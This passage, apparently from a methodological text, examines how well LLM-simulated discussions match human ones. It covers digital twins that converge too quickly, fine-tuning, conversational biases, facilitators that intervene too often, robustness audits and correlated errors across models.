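Only data from people can show whether a real electrician would have conceded as Robert did. The most useful are matched human data, which come from people who held the same discussion under the same conditions as the agents. Researchers can use them to test for premature convergence, in which simulated participants agree sooner or more often than comparable people do.

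### A simulated twin for each participant

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents matched data covering 2,788 US residents in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements. Some statements are factual claims, such as that the position of the planets at birth can influence personality. Others are moral or political, such as that euthanasia can be justified.

Each participant first rated the statement privately on a six-point scale, from "certainly disagree" to "certainly agree" with no neutral option, and explained the rating. In each of the three rounds that followed, participants wrote a short public post, read one partner's post and chatted with that partner for four minutes. Partners changed every round, so each person talked to everyone else in the group once. At the end, all four rated the statement privately again. A session took 25 to 30 minutes.

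The researchers then gave each person a simulated counterpart, which they call a digital twin. Its prompt contains the person's demographic details (including occupation, politics and religion), first private rating, explanation of that rating and first public post. This is far more information than most simulated participants get. The researchers also told each twin that it could change or keep its belief. Every twin starts with its person's opinion, so the starting opinions can't be the reason if the twins end up closer together than the people did.

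Chuang and colleagues ran the twins in two ways. In next-message prediction, the twin receives everything its person had read and written up to some point, then writes the next message. That message isn't added to later prompts, so they contain only human text. In a full simulation, four twins talk to one another, and the model writes everything after the first posts.

An earlier version of the paper compares the two for eight models on seven topics. An LLM judge placed each message on the six-point scale, and the researchers measured the distance between each twin's stance and its person's in the same round. This error was larger in the full simulation for all eight models. It rose from 1.04 to 1.28 points for GPT-5 mini, the most accurate model, and from 1.45 to 1.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had the largest increase.

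The researchers attribute the increase to errors that build up once twins read model-written text. That is probably part of the cause, but in next-message prediction the twin also has more information about the person. By the third round, its prompt contains two rounds of the person's own posts and chats, which show fairly plainly where that person stands. Simulated discussions like the car-ban debate correspond to the full simulation, so a good score on next-message prediction is weak evidence that they are realistic.

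### How far did opinions move?

The researchers measured convergence as the change in the standard deviation of a group's four opinions, which shows how spread out they are, from before the discussion to after it. For example, if four people start at 1, 2, 5 and 6 on the scale, the standard deviation is 2.06. If they end at 2, 2, 5 and 5, it is 1.5, a change of −0.56. A more negative change means stronger convergence.

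The table gives the results of full simulations with three small open models, for groups the researchers had set aside for testing. The last row is the average difference, in scale points, between how far a person's private rating moved and how far their twin's did.

| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in spread of public posts | −0.085 | −0.179 | −0.326 | −0.348 |
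| Change in spread of private ratings | −0.096 | −0.345 | −0.579 | −0.476 |
| Error in individual change of private rating | – | 1.732 | 1.477 | 1.258 |

People's private ratings hardly converged. The twins' ratings converged 3.6 to 6 times as much. The average Qwen group moved about as far as the four people in the example above.

This excess doesn't depend on the LLM judge or on the choice of measure. When human annotators labelled the opinions in 20 groups, private disagreement fell by 0.11 among people and by 0.33 among Llama twins. In another subset of 39 groups, the average distance between two members' private opinions rose by 0.02 for people and fell by 0.44 for the twins. Randomness in the output isn't the main cause either, since Llama's excess persisted at temperatures of 0 and 1.

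Across the 39 groups, people moved an average of 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the statement in private, while the twins moved 0.14 points towards agreeing with it. The simulation would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for the shift in opinion.

A simulated group can keep a realistic spread of opinions even when the wrong members change their minds. Of the three models, Llama produced the groups that converged least, which makes it look the most realistic, but its twins were the worst at matching how individual people changed their private ratings.

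Simulated agents can also match people's convergence in public but converge far more in private. In a different set of groups, which discussed 32 topics reserved for testing, the spread of Llama's public posts fell by 0.101, compared with 0.113 for people. A researcher who had only the posts would conclude that the simulation was accurate. But the spread of private ratings fell by 0.468 for the twins and only 0.081 for people. This is the opposite of conceding in public while keeping one's view in private. Part of the gap may come from the format, because the twins had to pick one of six options for their final private rating but could hedge in a post.

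How much of this movement is a response to other participants? For people, Chuang and colleagues fitted a simple formula known as the DeGroot model, in which a person's next opinion is a weighted average of their own current opinion and a partner's:

next opinion = *α* × own opinion + (1 − *α*) × partner's opinion

The best fit for public posts was *α* = 0.857, which gives the partner a weight of about 14%. Someone at 1 whose partner is at 5 would move to about 1.6 in their next post. For private opinions, the best fit was 0.924, which gives the partner a weight of about 8%. Even these small weights may overstate the partner's influence, because people don't express exactly the same opinion each time and a formula of this kind assigns some of that random variation to the partner.

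The researchers compared each twin's change of opinion with the initial gap between it and its first partner. The simulations that converged too much also moved most strongly towards the first partner's starting position. This could mean that agents are too easily swayed, but a twin at the end of the scale usually has a partner nearer the middle, so if it drifts to the middle for any reason, it also moves towards its partner. The untrained models did shift too many opinions from the extremes to the middle categories, whereas people tended to keep their original positions. Running the twins without their partners' messages, as in the solo condition of Hao and colleagues' experiment, would separate the two explanations.

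In a further test, the researchers removed the twins' initial opinions and first posts from GPT-4o mini's prompts, which left personas more like Robert's. The change in spread went from −0.28 to −0.57 for posts and from −0.32 to −0.59 for private opinions. Some of that difference may not come from agents changing their views, since four copies of a model without assigned opinions may start from similar positions. Either way, the transcript shows supposedly different people agreeing with one another. Most simulated discussions give agents much less of a starting position than the twins had, so their convergence could well be worse than the table suggests.

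### What did training on human discussions repair?

Chuang and colleagues then fine-tuned the three models, meaning they continued training them on a smaller, specialised dataset. Each training example consisted of what a person had seen up to some point and the message that person wrote next. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on new groups discussing topics from the fine-tuning data, and on 32 topics that were not in that data.

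| Change in spread of private ratings | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups, before training | −0.096 | −0.345 | −0.579 | −0.476 |
| New groups, after training | −0.096 | −0.062 | −0.080 | −0.222 |
| New topics, before training | −0.081 | −0.468 | −0.673 | −0.624 |
| New topics, after training | −0.081 | −0.116 | −0.298 | −0.201 |

On familiar topics, the excess convergence of Llama and Qwen disappeared, although the models had been trained only to predict single messages, not to keep a group's opinions apart. The twins' messages were also closer in length to human ones.

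One of the paper's examples concerns the statement that news organisations do a good job of reporting on government leaders. The person was certain in disagreeing, because billionaires own the big outlets and benefit from division. After the first chat, the person posted that news organisations had become propaganda machines. The untrained Llama twin posted that its conversations had helped clarify the issues and that corporate control might not be insurmountable. Like Robert's concession, this post is fluent, courteous and easy to take for a change of mind. The fine-tuned twin posted that the mainstream media push the agenda of their billionaire owners, which is close to what the person had posted.

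The repair was less complete on new topics, where Qwen's private ratings still converged 3.7 times as much as people's, and Mistral's 2.5 times as much. These figures may slightly understate the difference, because the researchers chose which stage of the training to keep partly using examples from the test data.

The larger remaining problem is that the averages improved much more than the predictions for particular groups. On familiar topics, Llama's average convergence after training was within 0.04 of the human average. But the change in private spread in each simulated group still differed from that in the human group it was copying by 0.557 on average, down from 0.804. The remaining error is several times larger than the average change among people. The error in how far an individual's private rating moved fell from 1.732 to 0.900 points for Llama, but only from 1.258 to 1.176 for Mistral.

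Some of this error is unavoidable, since the same four people might have ended with different opinions on another day, but it limits what the fine-tuned models are good for. On a familiar topic, they might give a reasonable estimate of how much a typical group converges. They are less suited to predicting which participants change their minds, or after which argument, because the twins are often wrong by about a point on a six-point scale. Even the two-parameter DeGroot formula, which generates no text, can be competitive with the models at predicting how opinions move.

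### Conversations that are too smooth

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* compares the text of simulated chatrooms with two existing collections of human chats, PersonaChat and Topical-Chat. Eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families simulated the chatrooms, which had two to eight participants. The simulated conversations showed three biases.

The first difference is in who takes part. When the researchers let the models generate the participants' social roles, most of the participants had prestigious jobs.

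| Type of occupation | Share of the world's workers | Share of roles the models invented |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% |
| Elementary and agricultural workers | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% |

The models' training text is a likely source of this bias. In a large database of books, professionals account for 52.2% of mentions of occupations, and elementary and agricultural workers for 1.7%. Comparing an English-language chatroom with the world's workforce exaggerates the bias, because a discussion among Americans would include few farm labourers. This bias is the easiest to avoid, because a researcher can draw personas from census data instead of letting the model invent them.

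The second bias is a primacy effect, in which the first topics raised dominate the rest of the conversation. The researchers extracted keywords from every message and tracked how important each one remained. Words introduced in the first seven turns kept more of their importance in the simulated chats than in the human ones. In one simulated chat, a participant mentions a park in the first message, and the others discuss picnics and relaxing there without suggesting another place. Two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek Reasoner, stayed on the opening topic less than the other models did.

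This bias may matter more than the first to anyone studying a debate. In the simulations of Tsirmpas and colleagues, every discussion opens with a human comment chosen by the researchers. If agents rarely go beyond what that comment suggests, the range of arguments in the transcript depends heavily on the researchers' choice. Someone using the simulation to find out what objections a car ban would meet could miss every objection that the opening comment doesn't suggest.

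The third bias is positivity. Simulated messages were more positive in tone than human ones, and the researchers found a similar preference for positive responses in the datasets of human judgements that developers use to train models. Consecutive messages were also closer in meaning than in human chats, both between participants and within one participant's own messages. This similarity increased over the first 30 turns, as the conversations became more repetitive, and was highest when the topic was a debate.

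These differences are statistically clear, but the comparison samples contain tens of thousands of messages, so even a small difference would be. The conversations also aren't matched. PersonaChat and Topical-Chat contain chats between two people, many of whom were getting to know each other or exchanging facts, whereas some of the simulated chats were debates among as many as eight agents. Part of the extra similarity may therefore come from the type of conversation. In one analysis, the researchers compared only chats with two participants and still found a difference, but the topics remained unmatched. The DEBATE data avoid this problem because person and twin have the same topic, partners and time limits. These data also support the general picture that agents are too harmonious, with a smaller risk that the comparison itself produced the result.

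### Do models facilitate too often?

Researchers can also later check whether a finding from a simulation holds in human discussions. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, the facilitator agents intervened after nearly every comment, although they were instructed to act only when necessary. They were reading comments by other agents, so the simulation did not show whether they would intervene as often in human discussions.

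*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) addressed this question with 1,224 six-comment excerpts from human discussions, drawn from Wikipedia, Reddit, a public consultation site, broadcast debates and story-sharing sessions. Many excerpts were unreadable, for example because speakers in a transcribed debate kept interrupting each other, and removing these left 721. Ten experts and six open models then judged whether, as facilitators, they would encourage something constructive, discourage something harmful, do both or stay out.

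The experts had training in language technology or digital humanities and experience labelling text. They were not professional facilitators, but the researchers taught them professionals' tactics beforehand, without guidance on when to use them.

The experts generally preferred to stay out, and they were more certain when they did so than when they chose to step in. Their individual rates of encouragement were mostly around 20–30% or 35–40% of excerpts. The models intervened more, especially to encourage. The contrast is sharpest in 36 excerpts where not one expert chose the label that most models preferred:

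| Choice in the 36 excerpts | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 61.3% | 5.6% |
| Encourage | 5.4% | 52.3% |
| Discourage | 29.6% | 22.7% |
| Both | 3.7% | 19.4% |

These excerpts are 5% of the total, and the researchers selected them for disagreement, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often models and experts differ overall. The excerpts do show what the models get wrong. Several contain little more than greetings, thanks or a host managing turns, and others consist of one person telling a long story. The models found something to praise in these excerpts, where the experts saw no need to act.

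The models could also be too gentle. In one excerpt about gender roles and childcare, a user aims a crude description of pregnancy at another, who coarsely dismisses it as a poor argument. All ten experts and both Llama models would have discouraged this behaviour. Three other models would have encouraged it, possibly because the exchange had the form of a debate. A facilitator that intervenes constantly can therefore still fail to help when a group needs it.

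A second test suggests that models are not always over-eager to intervene. The models read a comment with the three before it and answered yes or no to whether they would intervene next. The researchers compared the answers with what the real facilitator had done. OLMo 7B answered yes almost every time. But Llama 70B identified only 19.7% of the points at which a facilitator had stepped in, OLMo 32B 14.9% and Qwen 32B 10.5%, so these models answered no too often. A much smaller model, which the researchers had trained on past facilitators' decisions, identified 55.5%. Whether a model intervenes too much thus depends on which model it is and how researchers ask the question.

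Human facilitators also comment fairly often. In almost all the collections that identify facilitators' comments, they made about a third of the comments, or one for every two by other participants. An agent that responds to each comment by another participant therefore intervenes about twice as often as a human facilitator, though many human interventions in spoken discussions are no longer than a "thank you".

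The survey strengthens the original finding because models were also over-eager to facilitate when they read human comments. The simulated participants therefore can't have been the only cause, and the over-eagerness is a trait of the model in the facilitator's role.

The survey doesn't validate the simulated participants, who had no part in it. The human discussions were already over when the experts and models read them, so nobody could respond to an intervention. If the agents in a simulation calm down whenever a facilitator thanks them for sharing, people might do the same, or they might find it irritating and leave. To find out, researchers would have to put the facilitator into live discussions with people. The check succeeded because the original claim was about the facilitator's own conduct, which anyone can test by giving the same model different text. There is no equally easy test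 for a claim about how participants react.

### Why are matched data rare?

Large collections of human arguments have existed for years. One collection from the Change My View forum contains 293,297 comments by 34,911 people, about ten times as many comments as DEBATE has messages. Chuang and colleagues explain why such collections seldom allow a matched comparison. A thread shows who replied to whom, but not which comments a person had read before replying, so a researcher can't give an agent the same information. It also doesn't contain everyone's private opinions. On Change My View, the person who started the thread can signal a change of mind, but the thread doesn't record the others' views before and after the discussion.

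Simulated discussions also fail to capture silent readers. In a large Reddit sample that Chuang and colleagues cite, the most active 1% of users wrote 25% of the comments, and 27% of users posted only once. An agent that matches the comments may therefore resemble a small, talkative minority of users.

To avoid these problems, researchers have to run the discussions themselves. All four people in a group must be online at once, and if one drops out, researchers can't use the group for most purposes. Chuang and colleagues paid $10 an hour. At that rate, paying the 2,832 people they recruited for half an hour comes to about $14,000, excluding platform fees and pilot sessions.

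More funding can't buy human data on a situation that hasn't happened yet. If a city has never banned cars, nobody has data on how its residents discuss the ban once it is in force. Tests on new topics give some idea of the risk of simulating such discussions. The fine-tuned Qwen and Mistral models still converged too much on those topics, even though the topics shared a format, a country and a recruitment platform with the training data. A real new situation could differ in all of these at once.

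There is a similar lack of evidence about long discussions. The DEBATE participants talked with three people for four minutes each, in one sitting and with no outside news. A dispute among neighbours may run for weeks, during which people read articles, talk to their families and forget what they wrote. The Utopian Illusion simulations became more repetitive over 30 turns, which suggests that the gap between agents and people could widen in longer discussions, but half-hour sessions are too short to measure by how much. The DEBATE ratings also end with the session, so they don't show whether a change of mind lasted until the next day.

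Finally, a comparison covers only the people who took part. The DEBATE participants varied widely in age, income and politics, but they all lived in the United States, used the same recruitment platform and weren't a representative sample of the country. A model that matches them might still misrepresent Flemish voters or Korean pensioners. It might also misrepresent a smaller group within the sample, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. To learn whether Robert concedes too easily, a researcher would have to get a fair number of tradespeople who drive to work in a city centre and oppose a ban on cars there to discuss it with people like Leila.

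## Why do repeated runs fail to expose the error?

A researcher who can't recruit tradespeople to debate a car ban can rerun a simulation of the debate a thousand times for very little money. Repeated runs show how much the result depends on chance, but not whether the agents react as people would, because whatever makes the agent playing Robert give way too easily is present in every run.

### Random and systematic error

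Suppose a researcher scores the hostility of each discussion from 0 to 1 and wants to compare how two styles of facilitation affect that score. The researcher runs *n* discussions under each style and subtracts one average score from the other. The result can differ from the true effect among people in two ways.

Random error comes from the chance draw of words, personas and speakers. If the scores of individual discussions have standard deviation *σ*, the average score of *n* independent discussions has variance *σ*²/*n*, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2*σ*²/*n*. Systematic error, or bias (*b*), is the difference between the effect the simulation would show after infinitely many runs and the effect among people.

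The estimate therefore misses the truth by *b* + *e*, where *e* is the random error. The square of this is *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². If the researcher repeated the whole study many times, *e* would average zero, so the middle term would vanish, and *e*² would average 2*σ*²/*n*. This leaves:

mean squared error = *b*² + 2*σ*²/*n*

Only the second term contains *n*, so more runs reduce only that term.

Suppose the true effect among people is 0.02, the bias is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.30. The simulation's estimates then centre on 0.12. The table gives a typical 95% interval and the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error).

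| Runs per style | 95% interval | Contains the true effect? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.03 to 0.27 | Yes | 0.126 |
| 300 | 0.07 to 0.17 | No | 0.103 |
| 3,000 | 0.105 to 0.135 | No | 0.100 |

With 30 runs, the researcher can't tell whether the styles differ at all, which fairly reflects the evidence. With 3,000, the researcher is confident of an effect six times the true size. The hundredfold increase in runs cuts the typical error by only a fifth. In this example, the interval no longer includes the true effect from about 70 runs per style.

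*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) derives a related limit for surveys: the number of simulated answers worth using is roughly inversely proportional to a measure of the gap between people and the model. Formulas that account only for random error instead favour larger samples. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives one that requires about 4,600 answers per condition for a precision of 0.05 in a study with four conditions. Generating that many answers is affordable, but the formula has no term for bias, so it guarantees only a precise estimate of the model's own average.

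Published standard errors have the same limitation. Tsirmpas and colleagues estimate that one set of facilitation guidelines lowered the toxicity of participants' comments by 0.040, from 0.184 without a facilitator, with a standard error of 0.011. They correctly grouped the comments by discussion, since comments in the same discussion influence each other and aren't separate runs. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary across new discussions generated in the same way, but doesn't account for any difference between these agents and people.

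Comparing two conditions cancels the bias only if it is equal in both. If agents are 0.10 too calm under both styles, subtracting one average from the other removes the problem, which is a good reason to trust comparisons more than absolute levels. But agents trained to be agreeable might obey a facilitator's polite request far more readily than people do, and that would distort only the condition in which the facilitator makes requests. The researcher needs human data to estimate *b*, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that calibration works only with enough human data to make that estimate reliable.

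### What does the diversity score check?

If the researcher splits the 3,000 runs in half, each half will show an effect of about 0.12, and the two estimates will usually agree to within 0.03. Rerunning the simulation with a new random seed will give a similar result. These checks only compare the simulation with itself, so they can't detect a stable bias.

Comparing the transcripts with human ones is a better check, but it covers only the feature the researcher measures. Tsirmpas and colleagues' measure of repeated wording is a diversity score taken from earlier work:

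*div*(*d*) = 1 − [2 / (*N*(*N* − 1))] × Σ ROUGE-L(*cᵢ*, *cⱼ*)

Here *N* is the number of comments in discussion *d*, and *cᵢ* and *cⱼ* are two of those comments. The sum covers all *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and the formula subtracts their average similarity from 1. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two comments share in the same order, even if other words come between them. For two comments of equal length, the similarity is the number of words in that series divided by the number in each comment.

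In a discussion with three comments, Robert writes "The ban will ruin my business" and Leila replies "The ban will clean our air". The two comments share three of their six words, so their similarity is 0.5. The score then depends on Robert's next comment.

| Robert's second comment | Similarity to his first | Similarity to Leila's | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ban will ruin my business" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
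| "I still oppose it" | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| "I now support it" | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The score drops sharply when Robert repeats himself, so it helps detect simulated discussions that have become repetitive. But the score is the same whether he keeps his opinion or abandons it.

To compare simulated discussions with human ones, the researchers calculate the score for every discussion and look at how the scores are distributed. They measure the gap between the human distribution *P* and the simulated distribution *Q* with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each distribution with *M*, the average of the two:

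JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

Suppose 80% of human discussions have high diversity and 20% have low diversity, while 40% of simulated discussions have high diversity and 60% have low. *M* is then 60% high and 40% low, and the divergence is about 0.12 with logarithms to base 2. Identical distributions give 0, and distributions with no overlap give 1. The divergence increases when simulated discussions are too diverse as well as when they are not diverse enough, which is useful because participants who ignore one another also produce varied text. But the divergence could still be 0 if every opponent of the car ban conceded at turn 9, each in different words.

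Low divergence from human discussions also didn't make a model suitable for the study. Tsirmpas and colleagues describe the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the closest to human discussions, although the 32-billion version has the lowest divergence in most of their tables. Neither produced the escalating hostility that the researchers needed to challenge a facilitator. Only the small Llama model clearly did, and its divergence was among the highest, at 0.443 with personas, compared with 0.196 and 0.100 for the two Qwen models.

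### Faults that every run inherits

Some errors recur across runs because they come from the simulation's design. Tsirmpas and colleagues had one model play everyone in a discussion for cost and simplicity, and they acknowledge that this makes the participants and the facilitator dependent on each other. If a model responds well to its own style of facilitation, the participants will calm down in all 30 discussions of a configuration. Changing the personas and opening comments doesn't expose the error, because the same model still plays every role.

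Adjusting the prompts until the output looks right has a similar effect. With ordinary instructions, Tsirmpas and colleagues' agents ignored the antagonistic participants, so the researchers told the agents to respond to toxic comments. Hostility then spread, even in discussions with no antagonist. This gave the facilitator something to do, but the instruction partly caused the spread, which makes it poor evidence of how hostility spreads among people. The instruction also moved the diversity scores further from the human ones for four of the six models. The researchers acknowledge that their prompts and settings may have been "implicitly optimized" over many rounds of development. If a researcher rewrites Robert's prompt until he concedes at a believable rate, that rate is not evidence that the simulation works.

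A treatment can also change more than the researcher intended. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a customer deciding whether to buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price. They collected 50 answers for each product and price, so each point on their average demand curve is based on 2,000 answers. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, fewer people chose to buy as the price rose, but in the simulation purchases first rose with the price and then fell.

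Gui and Toubia found the likely reason when they asked the model to fill in details that the prompt left open. When the product's price was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a rival product and a longer time until the product's expiry date. The researchers had edited only the price, but these other details changed with it. In a human experiment, random assignment keeps such details balanced. Adding customer demographics to the prompt brought the curve closer to the human one but didn't fix it. Explaining the experiment's design improved the results for every model they tested.

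Adding a facilitator may cause a similar problem. In Tsirmpas and colleagues' set-up, a facilitator that speaks after every comment supplies two of the three comments each agent reads. The facilitators' comments had an average toxicity of about 0.06 or less. The participants may become calmer because the facilitator is skilful, or because they read less hostile text. A researcher could separate the two explanations by showing each agent three participants' comments both with and without a facilitator.

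Even a carefully isolated treatment, such as telling a facilitator to be firm, can be worded in dozens of ways. If those wordings produce different results, there is no single effect of firmness to measure. *Compared to What?* (2026) calls such a treatment ill-defined and suggests, as one remedy, varying the wording to show that the effect is stable. Running one prompt 3,000 times tests only one wording, so it cannot show whether the effect holds for others.

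### What changes when the set-up changes?

Changing the set-up may reveal errors that repetition can't. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) had models imitate 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. The people's scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. Cummins tried 252 defensible combinations of model, randomness or reasoning setting, demographic detail and way of presenting the questions. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

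The most accurate combination used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. Raising only the temperature, to 1.5, gave −0.18. The range was just as wide among combinations with a temperature of 0, where repeated calls vary little, so a researcher who repeated any one of them would have seen a stable answer that could be very wrong. Combinations that did well on one measure often did badly on another, as with diversity and toxicity. But the human benchmark is also uncertain. When Cummins split the 85 people into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as the simulated correlations differed from a human half.

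These simulated people answered questionnaires separately, but Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested agents that interact. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to earn as much as possible. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

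With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their persona was written as a bullet list than when it was written as a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study by the same team, found that GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. A researcher who had used only the paragraph would have concluded that strategic agents nearly always cooperate, and one who had used only the list that they mostly don't. Either researcher could have had thirty consistent runs to support the conclusion. Changing how the game's history was presented mostly shifted cooperation by less than 10 points, so it is hard to guess beforehand which choices matter.

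Testing agents one at a time can also understate the problem. The change from paragraph to list altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed fixed rules, compared with 75 when two agents played each other. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it for DeepSeek. Each comment in a discussion becomes input for the next, so the effect of a small difference in Robert's prompt could likewise grow or shrink.

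Ye and colleagues propose a robustness audit with five steps, which a researcher could apply to the car-ban debate as follows:

| Step | Car-ban example |
|---|---|
| State the claim | These guidelines make debates about the ban less hostile |
| List the choices to vary, and decide which are part of the situation under study | A hostile opening comment is part of the situation; a persona in list form isn't |
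| Fix the variations and the criterion for success in advance | Hostility must fall in every version, by at least half the original amount |
| Report how far the result moves | The effect in each version, including the failures |
| Limit the claim to what survived | The guidelines help only after a hostile opening |

The last example is what Ye and colleagues call a "scope-limited" result. If the effect disappeared when the researcher rewrote the personas as lists, it would be "implementation-sensitive", and the claim would be about the prompt more than about facilitation. The other two verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive". In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation interacted on a social network. When the researchers made connections between like-minded agents slightly more common, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 0.46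 to 0.54. Real networks also vary in how common such connections are, so the change limits where the claim holds but doesn't show that the simulation is faulty.

Audits can also produce inconsistent results. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents more recommended posts strengthened interaction within camps, while changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. In the October study, how often agents were active had a significant effect, but the number of recommended posts didn't. The October analysis corrected for multiple comparisons and the May one didn't, which may explain part of the difference.

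Audits can be less expensive than they seem. Five choices with two options each make 32 set-ups. Running each set-up 30 times under each of two facilitation styles takes 1,920 discussions, which would cost about $10 at Tsirmpas and colleagues' estimate for small local models. Running a single set-up 3,000 times per style would take 6,000 discussions and reveal much less.

### When every version agrees

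A result can pass an audit and still be wrong about how people behave. Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*, simulated work teams in 96 settings. These covered every combination of four team sizes (from three to nine members), uniform or mixed expertise, four kinds of task and three simulation programs. An LLM judge labelled each comment by type, such as suggestion, agreement or disagreement.

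The effect of team size depended on the program. Larger teams reached consensus more often in the program that generated each conversation centrally from a template. As team size changed, several measures of collaboration in a second program, Sotopia, rose and fell with no steady trend, as did consensus in a third, TinyTroupe, where it varied strongly. A researcher who used only the first program might have reported that larger teams agree more, even though in many human groups one would expect agreement to become harder as the group grows. Mixed expertise had no significant effect.

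Disagreement, tension and antagonism were rare in all three programs, and negotiation tasks didn't increase them much. This is the study's most consistent result, but it may well be an error that all the settings share, since every agent ran on GPT-4.1. Vijjini and colleagues had no human teams for comparison, so they can't tell how much disagreement is missing.

Repeating the simulation with other models may also fail to expose the error, because models from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this is more common among accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because when an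 unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But the study also suggests causes that would affect simulated discussions, including overlapping training text and similar training on human feedback.

Correlated errors greatly reduce the benefit of adding models. If the errors of *m* models have the same variance *s*² and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is:

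*s*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*]

If the models' errors were independent, averaging three models would cut the typical error by 42%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging three models would cut the typical error by only 7%, and adding more models could never cut it by more than 11%. Nobody has measured this correlation for unwarranted concessions, so these figures are illustrative.

Disagreement between models is more informative. If Robert gives way in most runs with one model and almost never with another, at least one of them is wrong about electricians like him. If he gives way in most runs with every model, people like Robert may really be that easy to persuade, or all the developers may have rewarded agreement in training.

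## What can simulated data support, with and without human data?

Data from people can settle which explanation is right. Researchers use such data in two ways, which *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls heuristic validation and statistical calibration. In heuristic validation, a researcher compares agents with people in one setting, finds the results similar enough, and then treats agents as interchangeable with people in related settings. In statistical calibration, the researcher expects the agents to be wrong, measures their error in a sample of matched cases, and corrects the simulated result by that amount.

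Heuristic validation can justify using a simulation to look for ideas. It can't support a confirmatory claim, such as that one style of facilitation makes people's debates calmer, because it doesn't establish a limit on how wrong the agents could be in a new setting. Calibration can support such a claim if its assumptions hold.

### When similar results aren't enough

In heuristic validation, researchers check whether simulated effects match human ones in direction or size, whether readers can tell simulated responses from human ones, or whether an expert finds the output plausible. Simulations can do well on these checks. In two large collections of experiments, simulated and human effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85, although the simulated effects were larger on average.

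Simulated data can match human data well overall and still be wrong about the quantity being studied. Suppose people who drive to work rate a car ban at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people who don't rate it at 0.7. Agents playing the two groups give 0.4 and 0.6. If the groups are the same size, people and agents both average 0.5, so comparing the overall averages reveals no error, even though the simulation has halved the gap between the two groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis based on those labels was off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

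The paper draws on econometric work to state two conditions under which agents could replace people without correction. The test cases must not be in the model's training data, and the model's errors must not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. A researcher can meet the first condition by using a model with documented training data or by studying events that happened after training ended. To check the second, the researcher must already know how people respond, which makes the simulation unnecessary.

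### Experiments the model already knows

Many heuristic comparisons use famous experiments because the human results are available. In 1963 Stanley Milgram published an experiment in which participants were told to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a man in another room, who was an actor. Rossi and colleagues discuss a 2023 study that simulated this experiment and found a similar level of obedience. The researchers had changed some details so that the model couldn't repeat what it had learned about the original.

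Rossi and colleagues don't find the match convincing. They think it more likely reflects a shared Western conviction that such experiments show how people behave. Changing the details gives only partial protection. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* points out that a model may recognise a situation even after a researcher removes everything that identifies it. The same problem affects simulations of past political events, such as the Flemish coalition talks.

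Results that were still unpublished when the model was trained make a much better test. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that compared models with people and found three that used such data. Only one also asked people to forecast the results. That study covered 70 experiments, and on an adjusted measure of correlation GPT-4 scored 91%, laypeople 84% and the older GPT-3.5 82%.

This is good evidence that models can do more than recall. But the laypeople's score suggests that many of the results were easy to guess, and the study didn't report how well GPT-4 did on those that people found hard to predict, where a researcher would learn something new from a simulation. Forecasting the average response to a message is also easier than playing seven people who respond to one another.

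### Correcting an average

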